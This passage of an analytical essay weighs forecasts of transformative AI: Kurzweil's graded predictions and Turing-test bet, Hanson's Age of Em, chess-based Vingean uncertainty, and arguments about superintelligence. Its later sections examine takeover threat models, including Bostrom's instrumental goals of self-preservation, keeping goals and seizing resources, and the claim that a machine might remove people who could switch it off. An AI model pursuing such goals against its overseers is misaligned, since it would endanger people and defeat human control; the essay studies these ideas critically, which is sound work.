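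Kurzweil and Bess disagree less about limits than they seem to. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually slows down, but claims that another replaces it, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expects the trend to last until intelligence has used nearly all the matter and energy within reach. Bess's chain reaction shows that growth must end, but not that it must end before 2045. The history of computing is some evidence that it needn't, though a handful of replacements is a small sample, and all of them concern computing rather than progress in general. Kurzweil admits that unaided people will eventually think too slowly to keep progress accelerating, and says that machines will take over. He therefore assumes the arrival of these machines in the argument he uses to predict it.

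Bess also criticizes Kurzweil for talking about the "destiny" of the universe. He says that nobody could confirm or refute such a story without standing outside history, and that it leaves out how close the world came to nuclear war in 1962. The first objection goes too far. If people wiped themselves out in 2060 and left no machines behind, the forecast that their intelligence would fill the universe would be false, whether or not anyone was there to notice. The second objection is harder to answer, because Kurzweil himself warns that if people handle the new technologies badly, "our very survival is in question". He can't consistently believe that and also treat the outcome as destined.

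### Grading the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in some detail, and several people have since graded its predictions.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, so 86% fell into the top two groups.

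Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to independently grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reported a roughly even split between right and wrong, which he thought pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. One reader who graded the same predictions more strictly gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20%.

Some of the disagreement comes from how graders divide up the text. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil and Armstrong split it into predictions at different points. The strict reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right, whereas Armstrong would call it weakly true if most of it was. These choices can greatly change a forecaster's score. Suppose he writes passages of five statements each, and each statement independently has a 60% chance of being right. He would score 60%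 if each statement were graded separately, but only about 8% if a passage counted as right only when all five statements were.

The same commenter pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or was Y at least once. If a forecaster writes in 1999 that "people wear computers", a lenient grader in 2009 can mark the forecast correct because a few enthusiasts do, and a strict one can mark it wrong because most people don't. IEEE Spectrum had similar trouble judging Kurzweil's forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. Tiny processors were hidden inside cars and washing machines, but laptops were still visible on nearly every desk.

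Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Thirty-four people returned grades, and 24 graded every statement, for a total of 3,078 judgements. The scale ran from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

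The graders agreed with each other moderately well. The average standard deviation for a statement was 0.97, compared with about 1.4 if they had spread their answers evenly over the five grades and 2 if half had said "true" and half "false". They agreed completely on five statements, which were clear enough for everyone to judge false. These included the forecasts that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

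At the other extreme, grades for the statement that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", had a standard deviation of 1.7. This is close to the maximum, so many graders must have given it opposite grades. They may have differed over what "rarely" means, or over which students Kurzweil had in mind. If one grader thought of a university in California and another of a village school in Malawi, they could disagree about whether he was right even if they agreed on who owned a computer in 2019. Another statement, that the worker's own learning was a growing part of most jobs, left Armstrong's readers asking what Kurzweil meant.

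The statement that the graders rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue. That looks like an easy prediction, though Armstrong defended it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. The second-highest rated was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move, which was impressive for 1999.

Kurzweil's defenders often say he gets the events right and the dates wrong. Some readers thought his predictions for 2009 were mostly accurate by 2019. But as Armstrong noted, many of the predictions are "once true, always true". If someone predicts a technology and people eventually build it, the prediction will look better every year, even if the forecaster had no idea when it would arrive. A reader also pointed out that two of the failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote,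 apparently came true in 2020. The cause was a pandemic, which played no part in Kurzweil's reasoning.

The grades don't show whether Kurzweil forecasts better than other people either, because nobody else wrote down comparable predictions for the volunteers to grade. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people's would have been a lot worse. Kurzweil's forecast was once paired with a rival's, at a conference in 2003. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said they would be available in five to ten years, and they weren't. Watson's date of 2053 is still ahead, and the drugs that doctors now prescribe for obesity work largely by making people less hungry.

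### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 is the best remaining test of his method, because he agreed in advance how to judge it. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The rules of the bet require three judges to interview the machine and three human volunteers for two hours each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also do well when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

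When Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence, many people in the field thought that machines would never reach it. Even in 2018, according to Kurzweil, a survey of AI experts gave a combined estimate of about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, so 2029 now lies between the two.

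Machines have already passed easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona. That is strong evidence that Kurzweil was right about casual conversation. But the result doesn't settle the bet, which has three more years to run, because two hours with a determined judge gives a machine many more chances to make a mistake.

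The bet also tests something narrower than human-level intelligence. As Kurzweil points out, a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would reveal that it wasn't human, so it has to hide what it does better than people. A machine could therefore lose because it was bad at pretending to be human, even if it surpassed most experts. A machine that won could still be unable to do some jobs that people find easy.

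Even if Kurzweil wins, he will have been wrong about the method. In 2005 he expected researchers to reach human-level AI largely by working out how the brain works, with a detailed understanding of all its regions within two decades. Neuroscientists are nowhere near that. Language models came from training very large networks on enormous amounts of text, using the cheap computing that he did foresee. His success in forecasting hardware prices is some reason to take 2029 seriously. It lends much less support to the brain connections he expects in the 2030s, which depend on biology and nanotechnology, where his forecasts have been least accurate.

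## Hanson's The Age of Em

Hanson (2016) addresses how people will live, the subject on which Kurzweil is least exact. *The Age of Em* describes the wages, cities, marriages, religion, retirement and swearing of a hypothetical future society. Hanson had objected to the word "unknowable" in 1998, and he meant the book to disprove the common belief that nobody can say where a disruptive technology will lead.

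The book shows that someone can write a detailed description of a world transformed by new kinds of minds, but it is harder to tell whether anyone should believe that description.

### One change and its consequences

"Em" is short for brain emulation. Engineers would scan someone's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of it on a computer. If the model matched the brain's signals closely enough, it would have that person's memories, skills and temperament. This would require cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells. Hanson thinks all three might be ready within a century or so.

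Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers will want a great many em workers. He also assumes that researchers will still understand brains poorly. They could copy an em or run it faster, but not redesign it beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems would therefore stay recognisably human, which lets Hanson apply what social scientists have learned about people. Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the 1998 debate, explains this choice of subject in aleph.se's *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. It is hard to say anything about a world run by minds engineers designed from scratch, but Sandberg calls the em world "a gap in the mist clouds covering the future".

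Hanson then asks what widely accepted theories imply about one subject after another. He chooses the answer that seems most likely, and when several seem about equally likely, he tends to choose the easiest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

Hanson calls an em that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain a kilo-em. A signal moving at the speed of light travels 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second, a little less than a human reaction time. He concludes that kilo-ems need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. This rules out a society in which kilo-ems chat easily across oceans, and few accounts of posthuman life rule out anything so specific.

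### From cheap copies to monthly doubling

The book's central argument is about wages and growth, and it begins with the fact that an em is software. A company could train one em to do a job and then make a million copies, each starting with the same training.

Suppose a trained em lawyer can earn *w* an hour, and the computer she runs on costs *c* an hour, including energy and cooling. As long as *w* is greater than *c*, anyone who makes another copy of her gains *w* − *c* for every hour the copy works. People will therefore keep making copies until the extra lawyers drive *w* down nearly to *c*. Human wages can stay far above the cost of food and shelter partly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate another lawyer.

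It makes no difference if most lawyers refuse, as long as one equally good lawyer agrees. Hanson estimates that once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and researchers have found a thousand useful mental tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Governments could prevent this by limiting copying, but they would need strong global coordination and surveillance. People with ordinary bodies couldn't live on such wages, so they would need investments, charity or government payments.

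Economists often write a country's output as *Y* = *AK*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), where *K* is its machines and buildings, *L* is its labour and *A* is its technology. If factories double *K* while *L* stays the same, output rises by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because there aren't enough workers to use the new machines fully. If factories can double *L* just as quickly, by building more computers and copying more ems, output doubles too. The economy could then grow about as fast as its factories could reproduce themselves.

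The argument doesn't depend on ems thinking quickly. Hanson says their speed alone should not increase growth much, which is consistent with his 1998 objection to Vinge.

Hanson estimates the doubling time from how long today's factories take to make machines equal to their own in quantity and value, which is one to three months. A passage quoted on Econlib (2016) by Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, adds the example of a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other parts took equally long to make, or in about five weeks if they took ten times as long.

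Hanson's other estimate comes from history. The world economy grew much faster after farming replaced foraging, and much faster again after industry replaced farming. If the next jump is similar in size, the economy will double every week to every month. He uses one month for the rest of the book. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the economy now doubles about every fifteen years. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years.

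If copying is cheap and legal, it is hard to see what would keep wages from falling. The monthly figure is much less certain, because a machine shop that makes its own weight in machines still buys steel, chips and electricity from elsewhere, and the historical estimate relies on just two earlier jumps. Hanson himself calls it "only a weak clue".

### Where Hanson stops

Hanson thinks that the cost of running an em will be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human brain to about a million times faster. The typical working em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and any physical body it needed would be about a millimetre tall. Bosses and programmers would run faster than most workers. Ems who could no longer compete could retire cheaply by slowing down. Ems would do most of their work by making "spurs", copies that work for a few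 hours and then end or retire.

The whole era would last only a year or two for ordinary people. Hanson gets this figure, like the historical growth estimate, by comparing earlier eras, each of which had a similar total number of humans. To a kilo-em, the era would feel like one or two thousand years.

Hanson doesn't try to describe what follows the age of em. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that even if humans survive the era, "I can say little about what might happen after that." Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) calls Hanson's book too conservative to tackle later eras, in which stranger minds may dominate. In 1998, Hanson thought a singularity would obscure our view of the future rather than block it completely, as Vinge believed. His own forecast extends about two years past the arrival of cheap ems.

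Ems are human-like minds running very fast, which makes them closer to Vinge's "weak superhumanity" than to minds of a different quality. Hanson can describe them because they are so much like us. The book is therefore good evidence that people can describe a world dominated by more capable minds, but poor evidence that they could describe one whose minds are unlike ours.

### The price of detail

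Every detail a forecaster adds is another chance to be wrong. If someone makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For twenty claims, it is about 12%. Details also make a story more vivid, so readers may find it more believable as it becomes less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

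The chance that all the claims are true falls much less when they share a cause. If all ten follow from one assumption that has a 90% chance of being true, there is a 90% chance that they are all true. In a mixed case, the shared assumption might have a 92% chance of being true, and each claim might have a separate 98% chance if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each claim is still about 90% likely, but now all ten are true about 75% of the time.

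Caplan thought that companies would copy the most obedient, "robot-like" people, and that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book were therefore wrong. Hanson challenged him to test this estimate on five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan reviewed pages that a random number generator had picked from half of the book, and lowered his estimate to 80%.

Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He found 19 claims that Caplan had clearly judged, and Caplan disagreed with 12 of them, or 63%. Six of the disagreements came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like, and two more from his related belief that ems would own nothing. All eight objections depend on whether he is right about how obedient ems would be. The other four disagreements concerned matters such as computer security and the size of cities. Five pages is a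 small sample, and one economist's disagreement doesn't make a claim false, but the exercise shows which claims depend on each other.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists other predictions that he thinks don't depend on how docile ems are, including low wages, fast growth, and the savings from training a few ems and copying them many times. But the first two aren't independent of each other, because both rely on cheap copying.

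Even *The Age of Em*, the most detailed account of a transformed world, contains sentences that rule out almost nothing. In his check, Caplan marked three passages "Very vague, but ok". In one, Hanson says that bigger em cities "could allow great increases in social complexity", which even someone who could see the future would struggle to judge. In another, he suggests that ems will stay loyal to brands for a long time, and then gives a reason why they might not.

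Hanson says the book makes "hundreds of specific forecasts" and wants critics to judge their average accuracy. He doesn't claim that all of them are right. If there were 300 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about two in a hundred trillion. But about 270 of them should still be true, and those would be very useful to a reader planning for such a world.

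### How likely must a scenario be?

Hanson puts the chance that events will match his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand", in a passage quoted by aleph.se. But he expects his analysis to be useful in a wide range of similar futures. He thinks it will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. If both figures were exact and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, he would be giving the assumptions a probability of about one in three. Neither figure passes the clairvoyance test, because nobody has defined "usefully informed". He was less cautious in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, where he said he was describing "a likely scenario".

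Hanson also argued that a scenario can deserve a book without being the most likely one. He guessed that perhaps a hundred times as many people were working on other kinds of AI as on em scenarios, and he doubted that other AI was a hundred times as likely. The first person to study a neglected subject can also make the easy discoveries. He concluded that thinkers should divide their attention among scenarios more evenly than they would if they went by probability alone.

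Sandberg tried to check this with a simple model, in which spending effort *a* on a scenario is worth √*a* if it happens. To his surprise, when people know the probabilities, the best plan is to divide effort in proportion to their squares. This split is less even than the probabilities, since a scenario that is a tenth as likely as another deserves a hundredth of the effort. By this rule, the hundred-to-one split that Hanson complained of would have been right if other AI was ten times as likely as ems.

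In the model, spreading effort evenly across scenarios works best only when people's probabilities are pure guesswork. Sandberg still sided with Hanson, because there are very many possible futures and more work on estimating their odds helps little. The case for the book therefore depends on how little anyone knew in 2016 about which technology would come first.

### Would ems still be like us?

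The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book, but in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) he doubted that ems would stay human for long. Employers could give them the equivalent of stimulant drugs without the bodily side effects. They could also suppress an em's interest in sex, which Alexander noted existing drugs can do, or control the part of its mind that produces pleasure. Competition would favour the employers who did this most thoroughly. He expected this to produce workers who would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny", so Hanson's chapters on love, friendship and religion would not apply to them.

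In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human habits are more useful than Alexander allowed. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices problems a focused one misses, and that people who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances. Competitive employers would therefore repair and reuse these parts of the mind rather than strip them out. He limited his claim to "the early em era of my book" and offered no assurances about the long term.

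That limit is a large concession for an era that lasts only a year or two. A kilo-em neuroscientist would have more than a thousand years of working time in it, and Alexander pointed out that she could experiment on thousands of copies and restore any that she damaged. Hanson's forecast holds only if she keeps failing to redesign the brain. If she succeeded after a hundred of her own years, most of the era would belong to creatures to whom little of our social science applies. Bayesian Investor considered the related assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand one of the least certain in the book.

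Caplan made a different argument for the same conclusion. He thought employers needn't alter anyone, because they could choose to copy humble workaholics and then threaten them with pain. Hanson answered that today's most productive people aren't robot-like, and that threats seem to work mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan had already objected on Econlib that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, so evidence from free workers shows little about ems who couldn't leave. He added that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb while working in fear of execution. Hanson has more research on his side, but nearly all of it concerns people who can resign.

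If ems did stay human, Caplan thought, ordinary people should be alarmed. He assumed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and calculated a chance of about 40% per calendar year. That requires about a hundred generations a year. Kilo-ems with 25-year generations would have forty, which lowers the chance to about 18%, still a frightening figure. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would treat people as we treat retirees. Most readers care more about whether people would survive than about city sizes, but he gives no odds of survival.

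### Borrowed institutions and bottlenecks

Alexander also suspected that Hanson was filling the future with institutions he already favoured. Hanson often assumes that fierce competition will push ems towards efficient arrangements, including prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson had promoted these markets for decades. Alexander compared this reasoning with that of John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted what the world would be like in 2000. Watkins thought that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Hanson had cited Watkins as a success, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

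Hanson defends his method in the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Simple Scenarios*. He writes that economists often start with a perfectly competitive market because it is easy to analyse and modify, not because they think it is typical. He accepts the comparison with a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost, and says that the lit area is a good place to start a map before searching the dark.

This is a sensible way to study a subject, but if Hanson assumed competition because it was convenient, his forecasts of prices and wages describe a simple case without showing that it is likely. The odds that they hold in the real world have to be lower, by however much governments, monopolies and habit are likely to interfere.

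Caplan argued that this kind of interference could prevent monthly doubling. Zoning laws alone could be enough, and so could shortages of land or materials, or any crucial job that ems did badly and slow humans had to do for them. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he wrote that the economy would never double even in a year. Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jump from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry, which obstacles delayed but didn't prevent. He thought that some city or nation would remove the obstacles once it saw that doing so might let it dominate the world.

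Hanson's reply explains why people would want to remove bottlenecks, but not how they would remove all of them. If factories need an irreplaceable material whose supply takes a year to double, the economy can't keep doubling every month, however many ems want it to. Farming and industry did overcome their bottlenecks, but the fastest growth they produced in any large country was about 10% a year. Caplan is almost certainly too confident in saying "never", but someone could accept everything Hanson says about copying and wages and still expect far slower growth than he predicts. If ems ever arrive, economic statistics could show within a year whose prediction was closer.

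### If nobody builds an em

Alexander's most damaging criticism was that AI would arrive before ems. Hanson had rejected surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level machines within about fifty years. He preferred what experienced researchers told him informally, that their own fields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander complained that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists a similar question about ems. He also observed that engineers usually build a machine to do a job before they understand how an animal does it, as they did with aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on how likely his premise was than on what would follow from it, and he wanted readers to judge him on what would follow.

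In 2016, as Alexander noted, researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons. They have since become much better at mapping brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Later that year, a team that included the Allen Institute used a Japanese supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, but they built it from general data about mouse brains, so it has no particular mouse's memories. In 2026 nobody is close to emulating a person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each cell behaves.

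Other kinds of AI have advanced far faster than brain emulation, without needing to copy anyone's brain. If the Metaculus forecasters who expect general AI in the early 2030s are roughly right, human-level AI will arrive decades before the first em.

In that case, most of Hanson's forecasts will lapse rather than turn out false. Suppose companies start selling cheap ems in 2090, other AI is still weak, nobody restricts copying, and em wages settle at fifty times the cost of running an em. Hanson's forecast about wages would then be false. But if another kind of machine takes over nearly every job in 2040 and nobody ever builds an em, there will be no em wages to compare with the forecast, so it should count as neither an error nor a success. Elementary logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, but a forecaster scored that way could get hundreds of predictions right just by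 choosing conditions that never come about.

Hanson also made unconditional claims, which events can refute. He said that ems were likely within a century or so, and that when they arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. The second claim now looks likely to be wrong. His estimate of a 10% chance that the book would be useful overall is harder to refute, because something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

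People can learn something about a lapsed forecast too. Suppose an engineer warns that a footbridge will collapse if a hundred people stand on it, and the council closes the bridge. Nobody will see her forecast tested, but laboratory tests of the steel may still show that she was badly wrong. Economists can likewise test Hanson's reasoning one step at a time. Companies already sell the work of AI models that they can copy at will, so anyone can watch whether competition drives the price of that work towards the cost of the computers.

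Sandberg thinks this part of the argument holds for any software that can replace human workers, whether or not it was copied from a brain. If he is right, Hanson's reasoning about wages and growth could be useful in a world without ems, though what he wrote about their clans, marriages and swearing could not. But "if AI can do every job, wages will fall to the cost of running it" is a new forecast with a new condition. Hanson would have to say now which of his hundreds of claims carry over, because if he waits, he can choose the ones that came true.

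## Predicting the result without the steps

Hanson could describe ems in detail because he assumed they would think much as we do. Other writers have tried to forecast what minds quite unlike ours would achieve, without predicting each step those minds would take. They usually explain the difference using chess as an example.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work about AI, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did, but they still knew it would try to win.

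A weak player can still predict some of a strong player's moves. If someone takes Kasparov's queen and he can take theirs in return, a beginner can usually guess that he will. She might guess thirty of his forty moves and still lose to him, because the other ten decide the game.

The result is far easier to predict. Chess federations rate players by a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A player who leads her opponent by *d* rating points has an expected score of

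*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which means winning at least 98 games in a hundred. Suppose that such a game lasts forty moves and the stronger player has twenty legal choices each time. Someone guessing at random has about one chance in 10⁵² of getting all forty right. The same person, knowing only the two ratings, can be nearly certain who will win.

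In his 2008 post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what he was claiming when he called Kasparov a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky played too badly to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would have guessed the same move for both. He answered that he put more probability on games that end with Kasparov winning. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, so against a grandmaster rated 2600 he should have scored about 0.81 points per game. If he had scored only 50 points in a hundred such games, that would have been evidence against Yudkowsky's belief.

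As a program becomes more capable, a person can become less sure of its actions but surer of their outcome. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge, but rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, for comparison with Deep Blue. For every position, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your probabilities therefore leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

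### What a passenger has to know

Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can't say whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict before he gets in that it will end up at the airport. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

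A commenter on the post saw nothing remarkable in this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Another commenter gave the example of a pinball, which takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole. Others replied that a pinball always rolls downhill, whereas a planner will go uphill for a while to get somewhere lower. A thermostat doesn't plan either, but it does adjust the heating to reach a set temperature.

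The commenter who gave the thermostat example was right that the situation is ordinary, but the example also shows how such a forecast can fail. The room won't be at 20°C if somebody has changed the setting, or if the night is too cold for the heater to keep up. Likewise, a passenger whose friend secretly means to kidnap him will be just as confident of reaching the airport, and the friend's skill at planning will only make things worse for him.

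A person forecasting what a superintelligence will achieve knows much less than the passenger, because the forecaster doesn't know what it will want and has no record of its past performance. Players earn chess ratings in games they have already played, but no superintelligence has yet competed with people for anything.

A later post, *The Futility of Intelligence*, proposes deleting the word "intelligence" from a forecast to see whether the meaning changes. One of its examples is a forecast that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. The reader loses nothing if the mention of superhuman intelligence is deleted. Kasparov's rating is different, because deleting it from a forecast of his next match would remove the evidence for the forecast.

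### Where chess is a poor guide

Greater skill helps more in some activities than in others. Any careful ten-year-old can draw with a superintelligence at noughts and crosses by learning the best reply to every move. Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed games of this kind. At roulette, skill makes no difference. Business, war and scientific research lie somewhere between roulette and chess, and a forecaster would need to know roughly where to judge how much greater intelligence would help. Starting positions also matter, since the best chess programs can lose to a decent amateur if they begin without a queen.

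But a machine doesn't have to be better than people at everything to beat them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses positions that Stockfish, a program no human can match, gets wrong. Stockfish evaluates them as wins because it has extra pieces, when they are actually draws. A human expert who can see this will still lose to Stockfish, because he can hardly ever steer a game into one of these positions. Similarly, people are mistaken to feel reassured by a list of things that machines still do badly.

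A game of chess can end in only three ways, and both players know them, but nobody has a list of all the ways the world could turn out. If a forecaster is sure that a superintelligence will get what it wants but doesn't know what that is, she can rule out only the worlds in which it fails. And if every possible outcome would suit some possible superintelligence, she can't rule out any particular outcome.

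The most important difference is that chess players want opposite things, and the rules guarantee that if Deep Blue wins, its opponent loses. People would not necessarily lose whenever a powerful machine succeeds. Yudkowsky and his friend both get what they want when the car reaches the airport.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the organisation formerly called the Singularity Institute, predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They consider this easy to predict, though they think it is hard to say when someone will build one or how it would defeat us. They compare it to dropping an ice cube into hot water, where it is easy to predict that the ice will melt but hard to predict where any given molecule will go. They tell a story in which an AI called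 Sable defeats humanity, but only as an illustration.

This conditional forecast is highly informative because it rules out every future in which people live alongside a superintelligence made in this way, whether as its masters, pets or neighbours. Someone who could see the future could easily judge whether the forecast was correct, apart from some doubt about which machines and methods count.

The forecast of disaster may not be an easy call, because it has two parts. The first is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The second is that there would be a conflict, or at least that the machine would pursue a goal that people could not survive. Chess is relevant only to the first part. If a reader gives the machine a 99% chance of winning any conflict and puts the chance of a conflict at 40%, she should put the chance of disaster at about 40%. Raising the machine's chance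 of winning to 99.99% would hardly change her answer, because nearly all of her uncertainty is about the machine's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for the second part. They say that training an AI to behave well doesn't let developers control what it ends up wanting, just as natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who invent sweeteners with no energy. That is a good reason to expect some odd desires. But plenty of odd desires are harmless, so they also need a reason to think that a machine with almost any odd desire would get in our way. The title of Kraus's (2025) review of the book for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that he didn't find the call easy.

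### Bostrom's three routes

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom described three ways to predict a machine's behavior even though this range of possible goals seems to make prediction hopeless.

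One is through design. If the people who build a machine can give it a goal and ensure that it keeps it, forecasters can predict that the machine will pursue that goal, and they may be able to guess the goal by asking who will build the machine. His track hypothesis of 1998 was based on this idea. By 2012 he was more cautious about whether builders could do this, and thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi than one whose goal was human welfare.

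Another way to predict the result is through inheritance. A machine copied from a human brain might keep human motives, as Hanson assumed his ems would. Bostrom warned that the copying, or later improvements to the copy, could easily corrupt those motives.

The last way to predict the result doesn't require knowing the machine's final goal. People who want to open a bakery, win an election or cross the Sahara will all want money first. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such goals and discussed exceptions to each.

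| Intermediate goal | Why it would usually help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The machine can go on working towards its final goal | It can make exact copies of itself, so losing one matters little |
| Keeping its final goals | A machine that came to want something else would stop pursuing them | Partners will trust it only if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
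| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can get good advice from others more cheaply |
| Better technology | It can get more out of the same materials | Learning to use the technology costs more than it saves |
| More resources | Nearly every physical project uses matter and energy | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

Even a modest goal might lead a machine to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really were 32. Unless checking interfered with another goal, it would never have a reason to stop.

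If Bostrom is right, a machine could have a reason to get rid of people without disliking them, which is the step Yudkowsky and Soares need. People are made of useful matter, depend on resources that the machine could use for something else, and might try to switch it off.

Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence would pursue these goals, not that anyone could foresee its actions. It might think of methods that would never occur to us, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered. He also admitted that the reasoning becomes much more complicated if there are several superintelligences, or if a superintelligence suspects that there are others.

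### Desires picked at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. He first pointed out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to take over a power station.

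He then imagined a superintelligent machine called Sia and assumed that nobody knows anything about its desires. He represented those desires by a function *D* that gives every possible world *W* a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy Sia better. If *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability that act *A* results in world *W*, the expected utility of *A* is the sum of *P*ₐ(*W*)*D*(*W*) over all worlds. Sia chooses the act with the greatest expected utility.

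To represent our ignorance, Gallow treated *D* as picked at random. He assumed that every world is equally likely to please Sia, that pleasant surprises are as likely as unpleasant ones of the same size, and that knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. He proved that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. This holds whether it is choosing between two kinds of jam or between seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena.

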